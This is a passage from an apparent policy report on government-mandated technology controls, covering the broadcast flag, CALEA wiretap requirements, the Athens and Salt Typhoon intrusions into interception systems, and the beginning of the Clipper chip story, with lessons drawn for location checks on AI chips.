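2. If the flag was present, send the programme over digital connections only with an approved protection technology.
3. Make digital recordings only by an approved method, so that a recording could not simply go onto the internet.

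By the summer of 2004 the agency had approved 13 protection systems, according to the trade magazine TWICE. Disc players, digital video recorders and computers without a digital tuner did not have to detect the flag, according to Converge Digest. Older televisions would not have responded to it either, so anyone who kept one with a digital output could still have captured unprotected programmes. As with HDCP, a single unrestricted copy online would have defeated the flag's purpose.

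The broadcast flag's descriptor had room for more data than the flag needed, and critics feared that broadcasters would use the space to impose further conditions on viewers. The FCC prohibited broadcasters from sending extra information in it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Digital Broadcast Flag* (2003), a law firm's analysis, this only partly resolved the concern. The descriptor still had the extra space, and a later commission could have changed the rule.

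### Why the court struck the flag down

Nine groups representing libraries and consumers, including the American Library Association, Consumers Union and EFF, challenged the order in court, arguing that Congress had never given the FCC the power to impose the flag. This argument did not require them to show that the flag would fail or that it harmed viewers.

In *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), the published version of the rules, the FCC relied on its "ancillary" authority, a power to do what its other duties reasonably require. It cited no specific provision of law that authorised the rules. It argued that its legal authority over radio and wire transmissions extended to the equipment people use with them.

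On 6 May 2005 three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held unanimously that the FCC had no power to control what a viewer's equipment does with a programme after the transmission has ended. They pointed out that the flag affects a receiver only then. In a passage reproduced in *Broadcast Flag Order vacated* (Solomon, 2005), they also rejected the idea that an agency may regulate everything in a field because Congress has given it some authority there.

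The ruling came eight weeks before the deadline, after manufacturers had had a year and a half to prepare. The flag's supporters vowed to ask Congress for the missing authority, according to the Cato Institute's *Broadcast Flag Burning*, but Congress did not grant it. CBS kept broadcasting in high definition without the flag, which suggests that Viacom's threat was a bargaining position.

### Narrow and broad definitions

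A narrow definition makes a mandate easier to pass and to enforce. Industries outside the 1992 Act's definition had no reason to object. The makers of digital tape recorders knew that the Act applied to them, and a customs officer could recognise a DAT recorder in a shipment. But the definition was narrow because the computer industry had to be excluded, and computers then became the main way to copy music. Congress could not have corrected this without renegotiating the deal that got the Act passed.

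The Hollings bill would have avoided that kind of obsolescence by covering all digital media devices. But that breadth gave chipmakers, computer companies and software firms a common reason to oppose it, and together they had far more influence than the makers of tape recorders. One failed bill doesn't prove that broad mandates always fail, and this one might have attracted less opposition if it had named a standard the industry already liked.

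The broadcast flag fits neither pattern. It was defined moderately narrowly, covering devices with a digital tuner, and the FCC had enough support to adopt it. It failed because the FCC needed authorisation from Congress and didn't have it. A bill could have provided that authorisation, but it would have faced the opposition that had stopped the Hollings bill the year before.

The definition would matter similarly for AI chips. A mandate limited to chips marketed mainly for AI could miss powerful graphics cards sold for games, which can also train and run models. Defining the chips by their performance would cover those cards, but the threshold would need regular revision as ordinary chips became faster. Each revision could bring in new companies with a reason to resist.

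## Wiretap capability in telephone equipment: the US law of 1994

Congress gave the FCC a clear role in a larger mandate on wiretaps, whereas it gave the agency no authority for the broadcast flag. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which became law on 25 October 1994, requires telephone companies, or carriers, to run networks in which the police can intercept a customer's calls with a court order. It also requires equipment makers to supply the features carriers need for this.

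### Why new telephone services hindered wiretaps

Police used to tap a telephone by connecting to the pair of wires that led to it, because those wires carried every call the suspect made or received. According to the House Judiciary Committee's 1994 report on the bill, *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government*, this took little help from the telephone company. If a problem arose, the police negotiated with the local monopoly.

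New services made such taps unreliable. If a suspect forwards his calls to another number, the switch (the specialised computer that connects calls) redirects them before they reach his line, so a tap on the line misses them. A mobile phone has no line to tap, so its calls have to be intercepted inside the carrier's network. The break-up of the Bell telephone monopoly also left the police with many more companies to deal with. People called the problem "digital telephony", which was slightly misleading because call forwarding had long existed on analogue networks.

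Since 1970 the law had required companies to help with an authorised wiretap, but no court had decided whether they also had to design networks that made one possible. In March 1994 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told Congress that an informal survey of police agencies had found 91 cases in which technology had obstructed an authorised interception. Some people still doubted there was a problem, so the FBI asked the agencies again, and by April it had 183 cases. In 54 of them, the largest group, mobile networks could not handle enough taps at once. In another 33, the police could not simultaneously capture the sound and the digits a suspect dialled.

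The FBI gave Congress the details on condition that they stay secret, so outsiders couldn't check them. However, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, independently interviewed carriers and switch makers and agreed that the obstacles were real. It had also found in 1992 that the FBI had not adequately defined what it needed, which caused trouble for years. The telephone industry's chief spokesman conceded in August 1994 that some new services would probably leave the police much less able to tap calls.

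### What carriers and manufacturers must do

Under Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), a carrier with a lawful order must be able to do four things:

1. Intercept one customer's communications without picking up anybody else's, normally as they happen.
2. Isolate the "call-identifying information" that is reasonably available to it, meaning data that identify a call's origin, direction, destination or termination.
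3. Deliver both in a form that the police can send to premises of their own.
4. Do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of communications that the order doesn't cover.

Manufacturers have an indirect duty to make the necessary features available to the carriers that use their equipment, "on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge". They can therefore sell interception as optional software, so a switch can leave the factory without it. This requirement is looser than most of the other mandates, which require the control in every unit.

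To keep the police from designing the network, Congress barred law enforcement agencies from requiring a specific design or prohibiting a new service. The industry writes the technical standards, and a company that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant (a "safe harbour"). Anyone who considers a standard deficient can ask the FCC to set another. The Hollings bill of 2002 had a similar arrangement, but CALEA affected far fewer industries and provided funding.

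The Act exempts "information services", which include electronic messaging. It also does not require a carrier to decrypt a customer's communications unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. At the time, the government was separately seeking access to encrypted calls through the Clipper chip.

Congress authorised $500 million to pay for changes to equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. This equipment counted as compliant until the government agreed to pay for the changes or the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay for changes to newer equipment themselves, and had four years to meet the requirements.

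The Act is hard to enforce. A court can order a company to comply only if the police have no reasonable alternative and compliance is reasonably achievable with available technology. A company that disobeys the order can be liable for up to $10,000 a day.

### How an interception works

*United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (Tatel, 2000), an appeals court ruling on CALEA, explains the legal test for a wiretap. Before the police can listen to a suspect's calls, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the suspect is involved in a crime on a statutory list. The judge must also find that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. If the police want only the numbers of incoming and outgoing calls, they need a pen register order, which is much easier to get because an officer only has to certify that the information is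 likely to be relevant to an investigation.

The police send the order to the carrier, and the Act requires one of the carrier's employees to activate the interception, so that an agency can't start a wiretap on its own. Carrier staff and officers previously had to be present at the switch, according to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. With CALEA software, the carrier's staff can set up interceptions anywhere in the network from one central location.

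When the suspect makes a call, the network connects it as usual and copies the conversation and the call data. A full wiretap order entitles the police to both, but a pen register order covers only the data.

The carrier then sends the copy to the agency's "wireroom", where computers decode, record and play back the calls. An ordinary telephone line can carry the copy of a conventional call, but not all of CALEA's features. Some carriers instead use an encrypted internet connection or a dedicated high-capacity line. The Act doesn't specify the method, and the choice can make a wiretap unaffordable. Two carriers told one Californian agency that they complied with the Act but that the agency would need a dedicated line to each of their switches. With about 225 switches and an installation cost of about $1,300 per line, the agency would have had to spend about $292,500 before it could use the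 feature throughout its area.

Separating call data from content is sometimes very difficult. If a suspect dials a long-distance company and then enters the number he wants to reach, the second number is call data. If he dials his bank and enters an account number, those digits are content. The equipment detects the same kind of tones in both cases and can't distinguish call data from content.

Internet-style networks create a similar problem. They break a message into packets, each with a header containing the address and a body containing part of the message. Carriers argued in the 2000 case that they could not separate the two, so a pen register order would give the police some content. The FBI replied that the police could use equipment that recorded only the headers. That might work, but the carrier would still have sent the police the content, and customers would have to trust them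 not to read it.

### The FBI's punch list

The safe harbour needed a standard, and the industry and the FBI spent years arguing over one. In June 1996 the FBI issued a document listing the capabilities it wanted. In December 1997 an industry body published J-STD-025, which included many of those capabilities but left out several. The Justice Department petitioned the FCC in March 1998 to add nine more, which became known as the "punch list". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, petitioned the FCC to remove two capabilities that the industry had accepted.

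Carriers could not have met the October 1998 deadline even with an agreed standard, because the technology to implement J-STD-025 was not available. The FCC therefore extended the deadline for newer equipment to 30 June 2000. In August 1999 it adopted six of the nine items on the punch list, two of them only in part.

Industry associations and civil-liberties groups then challenged four of the six punch-list items in court, along with the two capabilities the FCC had refused to remove from the standard. One of the four would have required carriers to extract every digit dialled after a call was connected, including bank account and prescription numbers. The other three covered details such as who joined or left a conference call, when a suspect used call forwarding, and what signals the network sent to his phone.

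On 15 August 2000 the D.C. Circuit set aside all four punch-list items. Tatel, writing for the court, found that the FCC had never explained how a busy signal or call-waiting tone identified the origin or termination of a call. The agency had also accepted an estimate of $916 million for the core standard and $414 million for the punch list without showing that the extra 45 percent was cost-effective. The FCC's lawyer told the judges that the agency had addressed privacy "with a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". The court also objected that the FCC had changed the industry's standard without identifying its deficiencies, although Congress had given industry the first chance to write it.

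The court left the other two capabilities in the standard, which were the delivery of packet data, both headers and bodies, and the location of the antenna tower that a mobile phone uses at the start and end of a call. The House Judiciary Committee had approved a draft that excluded a subscriber's physical location from call-identifying information. The final Act dropped this exclusion from the definition and said only that the police can't obtain location with a pen register order alone. The industry then put tower location into its standard, and the court upheld this requirement partly because the remaining restriction would be pointless if location were not call-identifying information. The FCC had rejected a more intrusive request from the New York police, who wanted carriers to pinpoint a phone throughout a call by comparing signals from several towers.

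In *Privacy and Law Enforcement in the Digital Age*, Sobel (2001), who had helped write one civil-liberties group's brief, called the ruling critical for privacy rights. But the court had mainly faulted the FCC's reasoning, and the agency reinstated the four items in April 2002, so the ruling only delayed them. By then the whole standard was late because of a list of features that the carrier Qwest estimated at 5 percent of what the police required.

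The FCC's *Assistance capability requirements* (2020), the rule in force that year, still lists the current version of J-STD-025 as a way to comply, even though the dispute has ended.

### How many switches complied

Nobody knew how many switches complied. States license carriers, the FCC had no complete list of them, and CALEA did not require carriers to prove that their equipment worked. The available figures come from the 2006 audit and the next in the series, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008).

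| Source and equipment | Share compliant |
|---|---|
| FBI estimate, landline switches | 10 to 20% |
| FBI estimate, mobile switches from before 1995 | About 50% |
| FBI estimate, mobile switches from after 1995 | About 90% |
| Five landline carriers, switches from before 1995 | 39% |
| The same five carriers, switches from after 1995 | 100% |
| FBI survey of 258 carriers, December 2005 | 60% |

The figures disagree partly because they cover different equipment, and the carriers' figures are self-reported. The FBI survey received answers for 3,858 switches, about 19 percent of the national total. It was voluntary, so carriers with poor results to report may have ignored it.

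The survey still shows why 1,530 of those switches could not be used for a compliant wiretap. On 169, the carrier had not installed the manufacturer's update, and on another 151 it had not activated the software. The remaining 1,210, nearly four-fifths of the total, had working software, so the manufacturer's supply of the feature was not the problem. The carrier's staff had no training in it or had not made it available to the police for some other reason.

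Even an activated feature could work badly. Between 2005 and 2007 the FBI tested 12 providers of newer services, such as internet telephony, and the audit analysed 50 of the faults the FBI found. More than half of these left the police with incomplete data. One system could start an interception only when the suspect's modem and computer were already on. The FBI could test only companies that agreed to it.

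### What the government paid for

The government spent about $450 million, nearly all of it on software licences. The FBI thought it would get a better price by buying nationwide licences from the manufacturers than by reimbursing each carrier. Between 1998 and 2003 it agreed to pay Nortel, Lucent, Motorola, Siemens and others, and the carriers received the software free. The deals also covered equipment installed after 1995, although the Act generally left carriers to pay for that. Manufacturers had little reason to refuse, since they could sell to one buyer a feature that their customers were legally required to have. But they would not disclose their development costs, so the auditors could not judge whether the price was reasonable.

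A licence didn't oblige a carrier to activate the software. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004) found that after nine years the FBI still had no agreement with any carrier to activate it at the locations that mattered most to the police. The FBI reached agreements with Verizon and BellSouth in 2005. The two agreements cost $4.5 million for more than 1,800 switches, or about $2,500 per switch. Another carrier had proposed $170 million, which the FBI considered unjustified.

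By then the landline switches mattered much less. According to the 2006 audit, 88 percent of the wiretaps that courts authorised in 2004 involved portable devices such as mobile phones. The auditors advised the FBI to reconsider spending its last $45 million on landlines. In 2007 Congress took back more than $40 million, and by the end of that year $5,037 remained in the fund.

Meanwhile, carriers kept obtaining extensions. In 2000, about 1,400 applied to extend their deadline to June 2002. Later rounds extended it to 2004 for 607 carriers, and about 400 applied for a further extension to 2006. The FBI complained that the extensions delayed the work, although it had itself proposed granting them in return for carriers' plans to upgrade high-priority areas first.

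The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had not filed a single enforcement action in more than a decade. An industry representative argued that the government had therefore never found a case in which a carrier broke the law and important evidence was lost. The FBI answered that it had nothing to enforce, because extensions covered the newer equipment and the older equipment counted as compliant until somebody paid to modify it. Local police gave another reason for the lack of enforcement. They didn't bother to get an order if they knew that a carrier couldn't carry out the wiretap, and one official said it would take three months to get a hearing on the carrier's failure.

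### From telephones to the internet

In 2000 Tatel wrote that CALEA did not cover e-mail or internet access. In 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. In May 2006 the FCC confirmed that these companies had to comply by 14 May 2007.

The FCC relied on a clause in the original Act that lets it treat a company as a carrier if the company's service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and including the company is in the public interest. Many people had reached the internet by dialling over a telephone line, and broadband replaced that use of the line. But the Act also exempts information services, which it defines as services that let people retrieve and store information, as internet access does.

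The D.C. Circuit upheld the extension in June 2006 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that broadband combines transmission, which CALEA can cover, with information services, which remain exempt. Judge Harry Edwards dissented on broadband because he considered internet access an information service as a whole, and he pointed out that the FCC had described it that way under another law. The same court had struck down the broadcast flag a year earlier, but in that case the FCC had no comparable clause to rely on.

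Unlike the spread of tracking dots to new kinds of investigation, this expansion was public, and people could challenge it in court. But Congress had presented the law as preserving existing wiretaps, and the expansion applied it to a network that most customers had barely used in 1994.

Encrypted messaging has mostly remained outside CALEA, which exempts information services such as messaging. Even a carrier would have no duty under the law to decrypt messages if only the users held the keys. In 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a draft bill that would have required companies to provide readable data under a court order, but it never became law.

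### How the function spread abroad

Large manufacturers sell the same families of equipment in many countries, so they have good reason to build interception to common standards. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes standards for handing intercepted communications to the authorities, and 3GPP, which sets mobile standards used worldwide, has its own. The FBI joined both bodies because many equipment makers were based outside the United States, one of its officials told the auditors.

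The FBI had only one vote in each standards group, so private companies could easily outvote it. In 2003 it stopped actively participating in an American group working on a wireless data standard after the members repeatedly rejected its proposals. Some carriers adopted the resulting standard anyway, because no other official one existed.

A technical standard can specify how a switch delivers a copy of a call, but it can't guarantee that an independent judge reviews the tap. American law requires a court order for the tap and requires a carrier employee to activate it, but these requirements don't follow the equipment when a manufacturer exports it. In 2009 Nokia Siemens Networks, a European manufacturer, acknowledged that it had supplied Iran with the capability to monitor local mobile calls. It described this as the standard lawful intercept function, but dissidents in Iran could not expect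 an American court to protect them from being monitored.

An exported location check for AI chips would have a similar weakness if other governments could demand the data. The damage would probably be smaller, since the location of a data centre reveals much less than a private conversation.

### The value to police and the objections

Police who could use the new features found them valuable. They told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that they could start receiving data within a day, instead of waiting up to several weeks as before. Carriers could also run more taps at once.

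It is harder to show that investigations would have failed without CALEA. The auditors surveyed police and prosecutors, and 641 of the 723 agencies that replied had conducted no electronic surveillance in 2004. Most of them said they hadn't needed it. Another 146 said they couldn't afford it, but only eight said a carrier had been unable to do it. Four landline carriers in areas with many wiretaps reported that about 1 to 6 percent of their orders required CALEA features.

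Price partly explains why so few agencies used the CALEA features. A traditional wiretap cost about $250 and one with CALEA features about $2,200, even though the second kind took the carrier less work. Carriers said they needed to recover what they had spent on equipment. Of the 82 agencies that conducted surveillance, 31 said that carriers' fees limited how many interceptions they made.

Suspects could also avoid the feature without breaking it. They could change prepaid phones faster than the police could get orders, or use a service that didn't have the feature yet. Some carriers introduced push-to-talk, which lets a mobile phone work like a walkie-talkie, before they had any way to intercept it. The FBI gave the auditors 23 examples of failed interceptions, and 16 of them involved push-to-talk. None involved landlines, on which the FBI planned to spend its remaining money.

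Civil-liberties groups objected less to court-ordered wiretaps than to features that gave the police more than the order allowed. Dialled digits and packet data were the clearest examples, because an order that was easy to get could give the police content that would normally require one that was harder to get. CALEA did not change what the police may lawfully collect, as its supporters could point out, but once the network delivers extra data, the public depends on the police to discard it.

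Another objection, about security, applies even if the police follow every rule. Software that lets a carrier's employee tap any customer from one office is far more useful to an intruder than a tap that somebody has to connect at a switch. The Act requires carriers to prevent unauthorised use, but intruders later exploited interception systems in Greece and reached those of American carriers.

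## Intruders in the wiretap systems: Athens and Salt Typhoon

In 2004 unknown intruders took over the interception software in a Greek mobile network and tapped about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. Twenty years later it emerged that Chinese hackers had reached American carriers' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. Critics of mandated access cite such cases as proof that somebody else will end up using a function built for the police. In both cases the function made the intrusion more damaging, but neither case clearly shows that the function let the intruders in.

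### Interception software that the operator had not bought

The Greek network belonged to Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, which used switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. In *The Athens Affair* (2007), Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the case, largely from testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

Ericsson's interception system had two parts. Software in the switch copied a suspect's call and sent the copy to a police line. A separate management program let the operator's staff enter each court order, and it logged what they did. Each part kept its own list of taps, so an auditor could compare them. A tap in the switch that matched no order in the management program was probably illegal.

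Vodafone Greece had not bought the interception option, so it lacked the management program normally used to supervise taps. But early in 2003 it upgraded its switches to a new release of Ericsson's software, which included the copying part. The switches could now tap calls, although the operator had no plans to use this ability.

IT World Canada's column *A case of wiretapping gone awry* attributes the software's presence to legal requirements. Greek law can't be the whole explanation, because the decree setting out procedures for lawful interception took effect only on 10 March 2005, after the taps had ended. Other countries' laws are probably a better explanation, since manufacturers sell the same equipment in many countries. A mandate in one country can therefore put a function into the networks of another whose government has not yet made rules for its use.

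### Why nobody noticed the taps

The intruders installed their own software in three exchanges between 4 and 10 August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, and in a fourth that October. They had also registered 14 mobile phones to receive the intercepted calls. When a target made or received a call, the switch connected it normally and opened a second connection to one of those phones, just as it would for a lawful tap. It also sent the phones text messages with details of the call, including location.

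The targets included the prime minister's wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many calls the intruders listened to.

The targets had no way to notice, because their calls worked as usual. Their phones encrypted the radio link to the nearest base station, but the switches copied the calls inside the operator's network, where that encryption did not protect them.

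The intruders' software also concealed itself from Vodafone's technicians. Ericsson had designed its switches to accept changes while running, so that upgrades would not cut off calls. The intruders used this feature to alter 29 of the roughly 1,760 program modules without a restart. Their software stored the tapped numbers in its own part of the memory, not in the switch's official register, and hid the interception modules when a technician requested a list of active modules. A disguised command turned off the log of operators' actions and the alarm that should have warned technicians that the log was off. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the software also falsified the checksums, codes that technicians use to confirm that nobody has altered a module.

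The missing management program may have mattered less than it first appears. It would have given auditors a list of lawful taps to compare with the switch's register, but the intruders had kept their taps out of the register. Evidence outside the intruders' control would have been more useful. For example, Vodafone's call records could have shown that certain phones always received a call when the prime minister was talking. Telephone companies already analysed such records for marketing.

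### How a text-message fault exposed the taps

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and the update stopped some text messages from getting through. The switch automatically reported the failures, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers examined the copies that each switch regularly makes of its own programs and data. They found two lists of phone numbers, and then the intruders' programs, about 6,500 lines of code. The copies had contained this evidence for months, but nobody had a reason to examine them until the faulty update.

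Ericsson told Vodafone about the unauthorised software on 4 March. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on 7 March, and the chief executive ordered them to remove it the next day. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that the removal almost certainly warned the intruders and denied the police the chance to locate the phones that received the intercepted calls. But their timeline shows no calls from those phones after 4 March. The intruders may have known about the discovery by then, perhaps from someone inside one of the companies, though three days without calls is weak evidence of this.

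Vodafone then lost much of the remaining evidence. In July 2005 it upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the switches' management system. The upgrade erased the access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups. It later destroyed the visitors' books from one exchange under its normal retention policy. The switches had kept their own transaction logs for only five days, to leave space for billing data.

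In December 2006, Greece's communications privacy authority, ADAE, fined Vodafone €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that blaming operators encourages them to conceal intrusions. Vodafone had disclosed the taps to the government within days, but it went to the prime minister's office and not directly to ADAE or the police.

Prevelakis and Spinellis name no culprit and could neither endorse nor refute the theories about who was responsible. Some suspected employees of Vodafone or of Intracom, a Greek company that wrote much of the switch software for Ericsson. That suspicion grew because Vodafone's head of network planning died, apparently by suicide, the day after the removal order, but nobody has established a connection between the death and the taps. Others suspected American intelligence, because the locations of the receiving phones matched property that the US embassy controlled.

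### What the Chinese hackers reached

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. US investigators began examining its intrusions into telephone and internet companies in the late spring or early summer of 2024, and the press revealed them that autumn. The Record's *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps* notes that the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had named AT&T, Verizon and Lumen as victims weeks before the government confirmed the campaign.

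The FBI and CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed the hack in a joint statement on 13 November 2024. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and obtained the private communications of a few people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that American law enforcement agencies had sought through court orders. The agencies did not say whether this information came from the wiretap systems themselves.

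On 3 December a senior FBI official, speaking on condition of anonymity, confirmed to reporters that the hackers had reached not just information but the systems that carriers maintain under CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The hackers did not always get in through those systems. At two of the victims, they had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system and the equipment around it. The following month, Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) still attributed the claim about wiretap systems to "public reporting".

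| What the hackers reportedly reached | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Call records, a few people's private communications, and information about court-ordered requests | Joint statement by the FBI and CISA |
| Carriers' CALEA systems | Unnamed senior FBI official at a press briefing |
| About 150 high-value targets, including people affiliated with Donald Trump | Press reports that Nextgov summarises |
| Databases of communications collected from foreigners abroad without a warrant | No confirmation; the FBI official declined to discuss which such systems the hackers had accessed |

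Access to the CALEA systems could help a spy who never listened to a call, because the systems also carry court orders for monitoring suspected agents of foreign powers, as the official noted. If Chinese intelligence saw those orders, it could learn which of its own people the FBI had identified.

Counts of the victims vary. Nextgov put the total at around 80 providers in the United States and abroad, including T-Mobile and the three companies named earlier. *Chinese spies infiltrated yet another U.S. telecom and accessed private conversations* (Tucker, 2024) reported that the White House disclosed another American victim on 27 December 2024, and later accounts give at least nine. According to Fortune (2024), the White House official Anne Neuberger said that the government did not know how many Americans the campaign had affected, partly because the hackers had been careful. Many of the breached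 systems also could not properly log activity, which made the count harder. In early December CISA could not say for certain that the hackers had left.

### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks. It relied on section 105, under which a carrier must ensure that any interception within its "switching premises" happens only with lawful authorisation and the active involvement of one of its employees. The FCC reasoned that a carrier can't ensure this if outsiders can break in, so the duty must cover interception by hackers as well as by the police.

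It added that carriers were unlikely to meet the duty without basic precautions throughout the company, such as changing default passwords, asking users for a second proof of identity and fixing known flaws. A separate proposal would have required a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, to write and carry out security plans.

Three industry associations petitioned against the ruling in February. The privacy group EPIC (2025) defended it, with support from two other organisations. On 20 November the FCC voted 2–1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal, according to USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), which welcomed the decision.

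The FCC's order, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), mainly argues that the ruling misread the law. According to the order, Section 105 covers only the switching premises, not the whole network, and "interception" means capturing communications as they travel, whereas many of the precautions the ruling required also protect stored data. The order also argues that the FCC may enforce CALEA only by making rules, and the agency had made none for this duty. The majority considered the ruling ineffective as well, because it did not tell carriers which weaknesses to repair first and treated small and large carriers alike. They preferred voluntary cooperation, citing carriers' promises to repair flaws faster, review access to their systems and share information about threats.

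Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. She read section 105 as imposing a duty to secure the network, and argued that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-backed hackers. She wrote that if the January ruling was vague or rushed, the FCC could have improved it through a public consultation. She had proposed one, but the majority declined.

The majority's reading fits the statute's wording better, since a duty to control interception at the switch is a narrow basis for regulating passwords across a whole company. But their claim that the January ruling did not address the threat is weak. They say in their order that the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and the ruling would have treated a failure to repair known flaws as a violation. The FBI's account of hackers moving from other parts of the network to the CALEA system also supports requiring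 precautions beyond the switch, as the ruling did. The carriers promised much the same measures as the ruling required, so the practical disagreement was mostly about whether the FCC could enforce them.

Section 105 and the FCC's older rules under it remained in force, but the order did not replace the ruling with a general security standard. In August 2026 a House committee reported that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and connections in the United States, years after the FCC had barred them from offering telephone services. SC Media's *Chinese telecom companies retain US network ties despite security concerns* reports that one carrier's network appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used, although the committee did not accuse the carrier's employees of taking part. The FCC was preparing a ban on Chinese-made data-centre components, according to an unnamed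 source in Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*. Such a ban might reduce one risk, but it would not make American carriers repair their own equipment.

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, November 2026) describes a report that CISA commissioned in 2022 and then withheld for four years. The report warned that outsiders could easily compromise American networks from anywhere in the world. Senator Ron Wyden said publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose mandatory standards and prevent the hacks, but that is uncertain. One weakness in the report was SS7, an old protocol that carriers use to exchange information about calls. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not used SS7 to get in, though one said it had helped them with early reconnaissance. Mandatory standards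 would have helped only if they had also made carriers repair the flaws the hackers did use.

### Whether the function or poor security was to blame

The main argument against built-in access is that if every switch of one type has the same interception function, a method of misusing it on one switch should work on the others. A carrier's interception system can also tap any customer, and it holds a list of the people the police are already tapping. And because a lawful tap has to be hidden from the suspect, the victim of an illegal tap won't notice it either. The security researcher Matt Blaze saw the Athens case as evidence that interception functions become inviting targets, according to a blog post by Spinellis. Another researcher, Steven Bellovin, agreed but put more emphasis on logging and procedures.

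The two cases combine the function's own risks with ordinary security failures:

| | Athens | Salt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|
| How the intruders got in | Unknown; possibly with an insider's help | Publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses |
| What the function contributed | Software that copied calls and sent the copies elsewhere | A collection of information about court-ordered surveillance |
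| What made detection harder | Short-lived logs and no independent check on the switches | Many systems without adequate logging |

In Athens, the wiretap function saved the intruders work, but it is hard to say how much. People who could secretly alter 29 modules of a running switch might have been able to write their own software for copying calls. Writing their own would have taken longer and might have caused more faults like the one that exposed them.

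The hackers could have stolen the American carriers' call records even if CALEA had never existed, because carriers keep those for billing and other purposes. But carriers hold information about court-ordered requests only to help the police. They received wiretap orders before CALEA passed in 1994 too, but central interception systems put more of this information within reach of a remote intruder. The public evidence does not show whether the hackers captured the private communications through the wiretap systems or in some other way.

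Two cases cannot show that an access function will inevitably be abused. Many networks have had such functions for decades, and nobody knows what share of them intruders have misused. But the known cases are a minimum. The Athens intruders stayed hidden for seven months and might have stayed hidden much longer if their own update had not been faulty. Better patching and logging would have made both intrusions harder or shorter, but would not have changed what an intruder could gain from the function. A government that requires such a function should therefore expect skilled attackers and pay to protect it for as long as it exists.

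### What would apply to a function that only reports

A location check on an AI chip would not copy the chip's data, so an intruder who misused it would learn where the chip was but not what it was computing. Unlike a wiretap, which has to be hidden from its target, the check needn't be secret. The chip's owner could see and log every request for its location, so an outsider's requests would leave a record.

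Someone still has to store the reports, and whoever does becomes a target. In February 2026 the FBI found suspicious activity on one of its own systems, which held the results of court-ordered monitoring, including pen register records (Associated Press, *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information*, 2026). The FBI later classed the intrusion as a "major incident", and press reports named China as the suspect (Thomas, *FBI Warns Congress*, 2026). The records did not include the content of conversations, but they could show whom the FBI was investigating. A database with the location and owner of every exported AI chip might similarly attract foreign intelligence services, which could steal it without breaking into any chips.

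The Athens switches also gave their own technicians false reports, and a chip's signed reports about itself can be false for the same reason. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software, so that compromising the switch does not also compromise the evidence. This would be harder to arrange for a smuggled chip, because Vodafone wanted to find the intruders once it knew about them, while a smuggler wants the false report to be believed and controls the building where any monitoring computer would be.

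Intruders might be able to make a reporting function do more than report. The Athens intruders could add functions to the switches because the switches accepted new software while running. If a chip's maker can remotely update the chip's location check, anyone who obtains the maker's signing keys might be able to replace the check with firmware that copies data or shuts the chip down.

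## The Clipper chip

CALEA let the police receive a suspect's calls, but that was little use if the suspect's phone had encrypted them. In April 1993, eighteen months before Congress passed that law, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which was meant to solve this problem. The chip encrypted calls with a strong cipher, and the government kept a copy of every chip's key, divided between two agencies, an arrangement called key escrow. No law required anyone to use the chip. The administration hoped its own purchases would make the chip the standard, but private customers bought very few, and the plan had failed by 1996.

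### A phone that worried the FBI

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls to anyone who had the same device. It listed at $1,295, according to a 2023 history by the technology site Gizmodo. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a public cipher with 56-bit keys. The FBI feared that criminals would buy the device.

In February 1993 the FBI's director sent the White House a plan (Sessions 1993). The NSA had designed a chip that could replace DES in the AT&T device, and the government would buy 9,000 of the modified devices for about $1,000 each. The leading option was to pay the $9 million from a Justice Department fund of seized assets.

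AT&T agreed and recalled the DES model. Blaze (2011), who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government offered the purchase as an incentive. He adds that the unit behind the device also made secure telephones for the government. AT&T therefore had a reason to please the government beyond winning the new order.

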